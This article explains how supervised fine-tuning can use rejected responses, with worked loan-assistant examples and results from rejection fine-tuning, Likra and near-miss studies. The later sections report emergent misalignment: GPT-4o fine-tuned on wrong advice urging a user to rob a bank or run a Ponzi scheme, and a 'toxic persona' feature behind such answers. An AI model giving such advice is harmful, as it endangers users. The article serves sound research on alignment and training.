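# Training language models on unsatisfactory responses: contrastive objectives in supervised fine-tuning

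## What does supervised fine-tuning do with unsatisfactory responses?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on chosen responses to prompts, which makes the model more likely to produce similar responses. Developers often sample many responses from the model itself, check each against a written statement of how the model should behave, keep the satisfactory ones and discard the rest. Some training objectives use the rejected responses too, raising the likelihood of satisfactory responses while lowering that of unsatisfactory ones. It isn't obvious that this works better than discarding them, because bad examples can spread bad behaviour, and penalizing one response can shift probability to a worse one.

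### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a bank's chat assistant has written "Your loan will be" and only three tokens can follow: "approved" with logit 2, "reviewed" with logit 1 and "assessed" with logit 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logit of "reviewed" rises to 2 and the other two logits stay the same, the probability of "approved" drops to 0.47, because the three probabilities have to sum to 1.

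The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi$ for "policy", the usual name for a model regarded as a probability distribution over responses. Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers use the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. A three-token reply with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.2 and log-likelihood −1.61 (in natural logs). Probability falls quickly with length, and fifty tokens at 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.005. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which trains models on their wrong answers to math problems as well as their right ones, attributes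 noisy gradients and numerical instability to this dependence on length, and computes its loss token by token instead.

SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood of $N$ target responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

At each position, gradient descent pushes the target token's logit up in proportion to $1-p$ and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. If the target in the bank's sentence is "reviewed", the pushes with the original logits are +0.76 for "reviewed", −0.67 for "approved" and −0.09 for "assessed". So SFT lowers the alternatives to its target according to how likely they are, regardless of their quality.

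Chen and colleagues explain that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence (a measure of mismatch) between the distribution that produced the targets and the model's own. Given enough data and capacity, the model copies the distribution the targets came from, so what it learns depends on who picks the targets and by what standard.

### Specifications, graders and labels

A specification is a statement of what responses must and must not do, precise enough to judge a response against. OpenAI publishes one for its models, called the Model Spec. The current edition dates from October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as built around five values. The values are too broad to judge a response by, but the rules under them are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes one that requires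 the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly said otherwise.

Examples further narrow what counts as unsatisfactory. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the October rewrite, gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply starts on the plan, while the violating reply opens with ethical questions for the user to consider first. The violating reply is polite and fluent, so a grader without the specification could easily have passed it. It fails only because it moralises, which the specification prohibits here.

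A bank that builds its assistant on such a model will add its own rules, which might forbid promising that a loan will be approved. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the model to follow a developer's instruction like this unless a higher-ranking rule overrides it. Mowshowitz found that ranking essentially unchanged in the new edition.

To turn a specification into labels, a developer needs a person, a program or another model to grade whether each response is satisfactory. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe one such grader in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They give GPT-5 Thinking the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric written for that prompt. In one of their 596 prompts, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku and the user asks for three. Under the rubric, any response other than one haiku fails. The grader scores each response from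 1 to 7 five times, with a rationale each time, and the response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. OpenAI uses this procedure to evaluate models, but a developer could use the same kind of grader to label candidate training data.

Graders make mistakes, and their failing labels are wrong more often than their passing ones. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) had a language model label all 4.2 million examples of a public fine-tuning dataset five times. (They call a response "compliant" if it does what the user asked, which is a simpler judgement than checking it against a specification.) Each pass labelled around 3% of the examples noncompliant, but only 1.28% got that label in all five. Compared with human annotations, the unanimous "compliant" labels were right 97.3% of the time and the unanimous "noncompliant" labels 86.7%. When a good response is wrongly failed, a developer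 who discards failures loses one training example, but a developer who trains against them would push the model away from something it should do.

The labels so far have been pass-or-fail. A grader can also give a response a numerical score, or compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Scores can be converted into comparisons, and also into pass-or-fail labels once the developer has chosen a cut-off (Guo and Wolfe put theirs between 5 and 6). A comparison can't be converted into a score or a pass-or-fail label. If the bank's grader prefers a vague promise to a flat one, for example, the comparison doesn't record that both break the rule.

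The difference is easy to miss because the same text can be given either kind of label. *Reflect* (2026) has a model revise its own replies to fit a set of principles. *Reflect* fine-tuned GPT-4.1-Mini on 1,664 revised replies as ordinary SFT targets and, in a separate run, used a preference-learning method on 1,364 pairs of original and revised replies. The SFT run assumes that the revised replies are good enough to copy. The paired run assumes only that each revision is better than its original, which may already have been acceptable.

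### Rejection fine-tuning

The standard way to use pass-or-fail labels in SFT is rejection fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues treat as the simple baseline for their own method. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "Will I get the loan?", and that the model only ever gives four replies. (A real model spreads its probability over vastly more.)

| Reply | Wording | Label | Probability |
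|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The bank will review your application and write to you." | satisfactory | 0.2 |
| B | "I can't say, but I can explain what the bank looks at." | satisfactory | 0.1 |
| C | "Yes, your loan will be approved." | unsatisfactory | 0.6 |
| D | "With your income, you can expect good news." | unsatisfactory | 0.1 |

One round then goes as follows.

1. The developer samples replies from the model. A hundred samples contain, on average, 20 copies of A, 10 of B, 60 of C and 10 of D.
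2. The grader labels each sample.
3. The developer deletes the 70 copies of C and D.
4. SFT runs on the remaining 30, after which the developer may start again with the updated model.

The distribution of the surviving replies has a simple form. If $r$ is the share of the model's replies that pass, here 0.3, then each satisfactory reply keeps its old probability divided by $r$, and every other reply gets zero:

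$$\pi^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\cdot \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is satisfactory}]}{r}$$

This is the success-conditioned policy, the distribution of the original model's replies given that they are satisfactory. It puts 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B, and it's what rejection fine-tuning aims at. The loss on the 30 surviving samples, averaged per reply, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{2}{3}\log \pi_\theta(A) - \tfrac{1}{3}\log \pi_\theta(B)$$

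which starts at 1.84 and reaches its minimum of 0.64 exactly at the success-conditioned policy. There C and D have no probability left. But they lost it only because A and B took up all the room, since neither of them appears anywhere in the loss. Swap their probabilities, so that the soft promise has 0.6 and the flat one 0.1, and the loss is still 1.84 with the same minimum. Replace both with a recipe for soup and the training file comes out identical. The model trains on 20 copies of A and 10 of B, and whatever the other 70 samples had in common never reaches it.

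Small samples make this worse. With four samples per prompt instead of a hundred, there is a 24% chance ($0.7^4$) that all four are promises, in which case the prompt contributes nothing to training. The prompts on which the model does worst are the most likely to drop out this way.

Developers still have decent reasons to discard unsatisfactory responses. Rejection fine-tuning needs only a sampler, a grader and the SFT code they already have. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran most of their experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* with SFT because it let them try many versions of a dataset quickly. SFT is also stable, because the gradient on a target token shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1, and the loss can't go below zero. A term that lowers a likelihood can fall without limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to negative infinity as the probability approaches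 zero. Chen and colleagues used a more careful term for wrong answers and still had to clip it to keep training from collapsing. Discarding failed responses also means that, grader errors aside, the model learns to imitate only replies that passed.

### Filtering against a written specification in practice

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) describe a pipeline of this sort in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They wanted to teach the open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution, or specification of character, with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, be pro-America, and prefer six listed cheeses. They included the cheeses because the original model has no such preference, which makes the training's effect easy to measure. Another model wrote questions to which one of the rules applies, and gpt-oss-20b answered them with the constitution in its prompt and an instruction to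 consider it while reasoning. The researchers kept only the responses whose answer and reasoning were both consistent with the constitution, mixed in math and coding problems, and fine-tuned the model on the result with the constitution removed from the prompt.

After the whole programme, the model almost always picked a listed cheese, which it had rarely done before. It is hard to say how much the filtering contributed, because the researchers also trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules before this stage and with reinforcement learning after it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) had earlier used a similar recipe to teach reasoning models the text of safety specifications. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes that method as using a reward model (a separate model that scores responses) to do the filtering before SFT.

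Kutasov and colleagues measured what filtering achieves alone. They placed Claude in invented scenarios that offer an unethical way to reach a goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a model acting as judge, Claude didn't take that option. SFT on these cut the rate of misaligned behaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, applied the same filter and removed the instructions before training. The best version of this method cut the rate to about 3%. The judge applied the same standard both times, so the filter clearly misses a good deal of what makes a response worth training on. In the better transcripts, Claude was more likely to reason about its values, whereas in the earlier ones it often just ignored the unethical option. None of the training runs used the rejected transcripts, so the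 experiment doesn't show whether they could have closed any of the gap between 15% and 3%.

### On-policy data, off-policy data and the reference model

The replies in the loan example are on-policy because they come from the current version of the model being trained. Replies from an earlier version, a different model or a human writer are off-policy. On-policy data becomes off-policy as the model changes. If a few updates move the bank's model to 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.35 for C and 0.05 for D, the hundred samples from the start of the round still contain 60 flat promises, while a fresh hundred would contain about 35. Under a strict definition, a batch is on-policy for only one update.

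The data of Khursheed and colleagues falls somewhere in between. They generated the answers with the same model they went on to train, but with the constitution in the prompt. Without the constitution, the model might rarely have produced these answers, and the training was meant to teach it to do so.

To measure how far training has moved a model, developers keep a frozen copy from before it began, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and compare log-likelihoods:

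$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For the partly trained bank model, this comes to +0.69 for A and for B, −0.54 for C and −0.69 for D. A positive number means the reply has become more likely than it was at the start. The "old policy" in Chen and colleagues' formulas plays a similar part, but they replace it with the current model at the start of every round, so it measures movement only within that round. Rejection fine-tuning needs neither model. Many objectives that also train on the rejected replies need one, but this takes little extra compute or memory, because the developer can compute the old likelihoods once, when collecting the data, instead of keeping a second model in memory.

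## What can an unsatisfactory response teach?

Rejection fine-tuning leaves the 70 rejected replies in the loan example out of its loss. These replies still carry information about the target of the fine-tuning, because the same model produced both the satisfactory and unsatisfactory replies, and its probabilities must sum to 1.

### Splitting a policy by its labels

Write $g(x,y)$ for the chance that the grader passes response $y$ to prompt $x$. If the grader always gives the same verdict on the same reply, $g$ is either 1 or 0. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the model's responses given that they pass, and the distribution given that they fail:

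$$\pi^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, g(x,y)}{r} \qquad\qquad \pi^{-}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\bigl(1-g(x,y)\bigr)}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is the satisfactory rate, as before. Multiply the first equation by $r$ and the second by $1-r$, then add them. The terms in $g$ cancel, leaving

$$\pi(y \mid x) = r\,\pi^{+}(y \mid x) + (1-r)\,\pi^{-}(y \mid x)$$

So the original policy is a weighted sum of a success-conditioned part and a failure-conditioned part, and the satisfactory rate is the weight. In the loan example $r$ is 0.3:

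| Reply | $\pi$ | $\pi^{+}$ | $\pi^{-}$ | $0.3\,\pi^{+} + 0.7\,\pi^{-}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 1/7 | 0.1 |

Anyone who knows the original policy and $r$ can therefore work out one part from the other. Suppose the developer lost the 30 good replies and kept only the 70 promises. Rearranging the identity gives $\pi^{+} = (\pi - 0.7\,\pi^{-})/0.3$, which comes to 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 for A and (0.6 − 0.6)/0.3 = 0 for C, the same target as rejection fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues prove a matching result for training. They build a loss from this identity and apply it only to wrong answers. With unlimited data and model capacity, the optimum of that loss is the success-conditioned policy.

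Sarangi and Sinha (2026) show in *Learning from Failures* that the same formulas hold for single tokens. The response $y$ becomes the next token, and $g$ the chance that the finished response passes if the model continues from there. For example, a model might continue the unfinished sentence "Your loan will be" with "approved" (0.67), "reviewed" (0.24) or "assessed" (0.09). Suppose that 10% of the replies that continue with "approved" pass (some of them go on "or declined within ten days"), against 90% for the other two words. The three words then have probabilities of roughly 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in the success-conditioned policy. "Reviewed" also appears in about 4% of the failing replies, where something later in the reply broke the rule, so a failing label on a whole response doesn't mean that every word in it is bad.

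### Why the satisfactory responses might be enough

The successes determine the success-conditioned policy just as the failures do, but without any subtraction. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that this policy minimises the SFT loss on successful responses. Given unlimited samples, a developer could therefore discard every failure and still reach the target. I think any case for using failures has to answer this objection.

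Russo proves that the success-conditioned policy, which is the training target, never has a lower success rate than the original policy. For text generation, if the trained model's loss exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$ per response, its success rate is within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the target's. With an excess of 0.02, the model's success rate is therefore at most ten percentage points below the target's.

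Sarangi and Sinha make the strongest version of the objection. They add a contrastive term to the SFT loss, which penalises the model whenever a success's log-likelihood doesn't exceed a failure's by a set margin. If the grader's verdicts are fixed, the success-conditioned policy still minimises the combined loss, for any finite margin and any positive weight on the SFT term. In the loan example, once C and D have zero probability, A and B exceed them by any finite margin. The contrastive penalty is then zero, and the SFT term is lowest when A and B have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

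Training on failures as well as successes can help when some responses pass more reliably than others. In one of Russo's examples, a policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success makes it choose the better option 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Sarangi and Sinha treat a whole response as one decision and prove that, in cases like this, the combined loss beats success conditioning if the margin and the SFT weight are large enough. They also fine-tuned a document-retrieval model whose outputs receive a graded relevance score. SFT on successes raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70, and the best combined loss raised it to 0.72.

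That gain comes from a different objective, though, not from information found only in the failures. The ratio $\pi^{+}/\pi$ equals $g/r$, so successes and the original policy are enough to rank the two options. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy among the actions that the initial policy already takes. In Russo's example, repetition would also lead to the better option, taking about 230 rounds to give it 99% probability.

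Experiments also suggest that most of the improvement comes from successes. When Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on its right answers alone, its average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 29.6% to 52.8%. Including the wrong answers raised it to 59.2%, so the right answers alone produced nearly 80% of the total gain. The other 6.4 points are still worth having, and an argument that assumes unlimited data can't explain them. An explanation has to start from finite samples and imperfect learning, which Russo's theory mostly leaves aside.

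### When satisfactory responses are rare

Suppose the bank adopts a stricter specification and only 2% of the assistant's replies pass. Out of a thousand samples, rejection fine-tuning then trains on about 20 and discards the other 980. Say that all 20 passing replies greet the customer by name, and 14 mention that the bank decides in writing. Among the 980 failures, 950 also greet the customer by name, but only 30 mention a written decision. The greeting therefore has almost nothing to do with passing, although it would look like the more important feature to someone who saw only the 20 passing replies. SFT on those 20 raises the likelihood of both features, and of any incidental wording in the replies. A loss that also lowers the likelihood of the failures, with equal total weight on each group, largely cancels the effect of shared features such as the greeting, and keeps the effect of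 features that distinguish the groups, such as mentioning a written decision.

When 20 replies succeed and 980 fail, the passing labels carry more information in total than the failing ones, even though there are 49 times as many failures. A failing label adds little because 98% of replies fail. Each passing label carries 5.6 bits and each failing label 0.03, for totals of 113 and 29 bits.

The identity also magnifies errors when $r$ is small. With $r = 0.02$, calculating the successes from the failures requires dividing by 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in a reply's share of the failures becomes an error of 49 points in its share of the successes. The failures can help show what sets good replies apart, but they can't fill in the details of good replies that the developer never sampled.

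Rejection fine-tuning also leaves out most of the prompts. If the thousand samples are four replies to each of 250 prompts, about 230 of the prompts ($0.98^4$, or 92%) have no satisfactory reply. All 250 have failures, but whether the failures on those 230 prompts help depends on the loss. When a prompt has no successes, the estimate of $r$ is zero, so the wrong-answer loss of Chen and colleagues is constant and has no gradient. Their algorithm skips such prompts.

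### Boundaries that good examples never show

A second argument for training on failures comes from learning theory. In the 1960s E. Mark Gold studied learners that try to identify a set of sentences (a "language") from examples of its members. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that this is difficult because no correct example will contradict a guess that is too broad. If a model has learned the rule "any polite reply about the loan is fine", then A, B and every other satisfactory reply in its training data will fit that rule. Only a polite reply with a failing label can show that the rule is wrong.

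Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply this to a detector that must eventually decide whether a language model produces any false statements. They prove that if the detector sees only true statements, detection is exactly as hard as identifying the whole set of true statements, which is impossible for most collections of candidate sets. Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector sees both true and false statements, labelled as such.

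Gold's result is compatible with the argument that successes suffice in the limit, because that argument assumes the learner has the complete distribution of satisfactory responses. Gold's learner has seen only finitely many of infinitely many sentences at any point, so it can't treat a sentence's absence as proof that the sentence is wrong.

Detection is also harder than the bank assistant's job. Karbasi and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Mullainathan's earlier proof that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, a learner can generate new valid sentences from valid examples alone. The assistant could likewise stay far from the boundary by answering every loan question with A, but it would be less useful. A customer who asks "Do most people with my income get approved?" needs an answer that comes close to a promise without being one, and having seen replies that do make a promise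 helps the assistant write it.

### What a failure leaves out

A failing label on C, "Yes, your loan will be approved", rules out that reply but doesn't show what the assistant should have written. The model could still give the soft promise D or a recipe for soup. If training removed C and divided its probability among the other three replies in proportion to their existing probabilities, D would rise from 0.1 to 0.25.

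Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) give a sense of how much is missing in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Their learner has to find a hidden chain of $L$ correct reasoning steps, with $|S|$ candidates for each step. They bound a measure of the problem's difficulty for four kinds of feedback. The measure is roughly the number of attempts that can still be informative before the feedback determines the answer. The last column leaves out constant factors and assumes five steps with ten candidates each.

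| Feedback on an attempt | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $\lvert S\rvert^{L}$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

These bounds don't carry over directly to fine-tuning. They apply to a learner that reads feedback and tries again with no knowledge of which steps are plausible, while a pretrained model starts with a strong prior about what a good answer looks like. But the ordering shows why failures alone are poor instruction. They don't show the model what to do instead, which it has to learn from satisfactory examples or from pretraining.

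### Scoring answers against a model of wrong answers

The most surprising part of an experiment in Hamdan and Yuret's *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) is how much pretraining can supply. They trained two separate adapters (small sets of extra weights) for Mistral-7B, an open model, on ARC, a benchmark of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. One adapter, the positive head, learned from questions paired with their correct answers. The other, the negative head, learned from the same questions paired with a wrong option picked at random. Both started from the same base model and used ordinary maximum-likelihood training, so the negative head learned to imitate wrong answers.

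Hamdan and Yuret combine the two heads only at test time. They score each option by its log-likelihood under the positive head minus its log-likelihood under the negative head, and pick the option with the highest score. They call the combination Likra, for "likelihood ratio". Suppose the question is which substance is a compound, and the positive head gives "table salt" a log-likelihood of −2.0 and "salt water" −1.8. Alone, the positive head would pick salt water, which is wrong. If the negative head gives them −3.5 and −1.5, the differences are +1.5 and −0.3, so Likra picks table salt.

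The split of the policy suggests why subtraction should help. Dividing the two conditioned policies gives

$$\frac{\pi^{+}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{-}(y \mid x)} = \frac{g(x,y)}{1-g(x,y)}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}$$

The original policy cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio depends only on an answer's odds of being right. The answer's likelihood under the positive head still reflects how natural it sounds. The equation doesn't apply exactly to Likra, because the people who wrote the tests supplied its wrong answers, not the model, but preferences that both heads inherit from the base model should cancel in the same way.

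Accuracy in percent, on ARC and on a text-completion benchmark called HellaSwag, was as follows.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Correct answers only | Wrong answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
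| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

With Mistral-7B on ARC, most of the accuracy gain came suddenly, between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128, which takes only eight more updates, added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The correct answers were almost dispensable. When the untrained base model replaced the positive head, the learning curve had much the same shape and still ended far above SFT.

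Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. They trained one negative head on incorrect options for the same question, one on irrelevant options from other ARC questions, and one on unrelated text from another benchmark, such as "is playing the piano" as an answer to the question about compounds. More plausible wrong answers gave higher accuracy, but even with the unrelated text Likra reached 70%, compared with 66% for SFT. Such text can't teach the model anything about compounds. A head trained on it may mostly measure how likely a phrase is regardless of the question, and subtracting that would be useful in itself.

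Hamdan and Yuret also tracked how the likelihood of each kind of answer changed on the test questions. Training on correct answers made correct answers more likely but hardly lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. The negative head made wrong answers much more likely and correct ones less likely, even though it was fine-tuned only on wrong answers. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge and that training on wrong answers made it usable, since a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much scientific knowledge.

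That seems right, but the negative head could also be learning how test writers phrase wrong options. This is most concerning for HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings. On ARC, this style can't fully explain the benefit, because wrong options from other questions share it but helped less than wrong options from the same question.

Likra's bigger limitation is that it only chooses among answers that someone else has supplied. Hamdan and Yuret say that its two-headed structure makes it hard to generate text, and suggest using Likra to evaluate answers or detect hallucinations. The experiment is good evidence that wrong answers help a model tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't establish that a model trained against them would write better answers.

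### Near misses

The idea that plausible mistakes are the most instructive is much older than language models. Winston (1970), in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, built a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy-block structures, and used "near misses" as its negative examples. Two uprights with a block across them make an arch, but if the uprights touch, they don't. Because so little differs, the program can tell that the gap matters. A heap of blocks isn't an arch either, but it differs in so many ways that the program couldn't tell which of them counts. For the bank's reply A, a near miss would be "The bank will review your application and approve it." It has the same opening and the same tone, and only the last few words break the rule. (Very similar pairs bring a danger of their own, because lowering one response can drag down the words it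 shares with the other.)

For longer responses, it matters where the mistake is. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found that training only on successful solutions can make a model worse. The grader checked only the final answer, so some passing solutions contained mistaken or irrelevant steps. When the researchers added more such steps, a model trained on the resulting solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones didn't help either, since this penalises the good steps in a failed solution along with the bad.

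Training worked when they located the point of failure. They sampled several continuations after each step of an incorrect solution, found the first step from which the model rarely recovered, and trained against the solution up to that point. This improved accuracy as much as an eightfold increase in synthetic problems would, while rejection fine-tuning was equivalent to a twofold increase. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, they had replaced a bare failing label with the position of the mistake.

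Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, went a step further and trained a model to produce near misses on purpose. Their generator, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned by reinforcement learning on math problems with the usual reward turned upside down:

- A well-formed solution with a wrong answer earns 1 point, plus bonuses for how good the reasoning looks to a reward model and to a language model acting as judge.
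- A well-formed solution with the right answer earns only the judge's bonus.
- A malformed solution earns −1, because the generator could otherwise "fail" simply by leaving out the answer.

The wrong solutions it produces are hard to spot. The reward model scores them much closer to correct solutions than it scores ordinary wrong ones. They tend to contain a false fact or misapplied theorem inside an otherwise coherent argument, whereas ordinary wrong solutions are more often plainly illogical. Di and colleagues paired these wrong solutions with correct ones from the model they wanted to improve, and trained that model to prefer the correct ones. They did this with three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and compared the results with those from other sources of rejected solutions. The table gives the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in points, relative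 to reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | Generated near misses | Generator trained with a judge only | Ordinary wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.6 | −0.2 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.3 | −2.4 | −0.6 |

These figures are averages of the seven individual scores that Di and colleagues report. Their abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%, which doesn't match those scores. Near misses were the only kind of rejected solution that helped all three models, but the gains were small and uneven. The 7B model went from 11.0% to 14.7% on a 30-problem competition, or about one more problem solved, while its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 39.9% to 36.4%. The damage from the other kinds of rejected solution was more striking than these gains.

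Mislabelled responses had the largest effect. In a separate test on the 7B model before any reinforcement learning, training on near misses raised its average on the five math benchmarks from 33.3% to 34.5%. When Di and colleagues stopped requiring the generator's answers to be wrong, so that some of the "rejected" solutions could be correct, the same training lowered the average to 27.0%.

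## What happens when unsatisfactory responses are imitated, with or without a label?

The simplest way to use the failures is to leave them in the fine-tuning data. If the bank's developer ran SFT on all hundred samples, the loss would be lowest at the distribution they came from, and the assistant would go on promising loans 70% of the time. SFT on the 70 failures alone would push the model toward the failure-conditioned policy, which always promises a loan. Both outcomes are bad, but they affect only loan questions. The stronger argument for discarding failures is that a model fine-tuned on bad answers to one kind of question can start to misbehave on unrelated questions.

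### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and showed that it isn't limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer from one field at a time.

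The evaluation used 44 prompts, most of them far from the training topic. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. After training on wrong car-maintenance advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. That difference may come partly from the grading, because the graders excluded absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors produced more of those.

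Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Their explanation fits the way SFT works, because the loss falls whenever the wrong answers become more likely. Strengthening a character who would give wrong answers is one way to make thousands of them more likely at once, but it also strengthens the character's other behavior.

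A model can become misaligned without imitating bad text. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only scores and no bad examples, and it became misaligned too.

### How much bad data it takes

Graders make mistakes, so rejection fine-tuning always lets some failures through. To test how many bad examples it takes to misalign a model, Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect examples in a dataset of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough for mild misalignment, whereas insecure code took 75%. They warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, because data poisoning changed models' behaviour at much smaller shares in earlier work. The toxic-persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

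Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o, in which incorrect answers made up 10% to 90% of the 6,000 examples. The middle columns below give the percentage of answers to general questions that a language-model judge rated as evil. The last column gives the percentage of coding answers that it rated as poor or dangerous.

| Incorrect share | Evil, after obvious finance errors | Evil, after subtle finance errors | Evil, after insecure code | Bad code, after insecure code |
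|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 75% | 9.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 29 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 38.9 | 0 | 49 |

Bad financial advice caused misalignment only somewhere above 50%, and insecure code never did. Misalignment seems to appear much more readily in the OpenAI result, but both results can be right because the tests differed. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, while Wang and colleagues sampled. Suppose that training raises the probability of a malicious answer from 0 to 0.1. Sampling will produce one in about one try out of ten, but a test at temperature 0 will find none until the malicious answer becomes the most likely one.

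The thresholds also come from different subjects, the low one from health advice and the high one from finance. Comparing health results would be more natural, but Ouyang and colleagues print their finance figures a second time in place of the health results. Both studies do find that the effects of training on insecure code spread less than those of training on bad advice. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the data, not to anything special about code.

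Ouyang and colleagues' tables don't support the claim in their abstract that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance in the trained field. GPT-4o gave poor or dangerous answers to 4% of the coding questions before any fine-tuning, and to about the same share after fine-tuning on data with 10% or 25% bad code. The share of finance answers rated excellent fell from 89% to 16% when only 10% of the data was obviously wrong. But nearly all the other answers were still rated good, and no model was fine-tuned on entirely correct data for comparison, so the drop could reflect the style of the training answers.

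A filtered dataset with ordinary grader errors is still well below all these thresholds. For example, if a developer kept only the examples that Glass and Miron's grader passed unanimously, about 3% of those kept would be bad. A dataset that keeps all its failures could easily exceed the thresholds, given that 70% of the samples at the bank fail.

Emergent misalignment also proved easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 updates on four examples each. (This makes 140 examples, but the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of updates. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another field seem to suppress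 the general misalignment but leave more of the original bad behavior in place.

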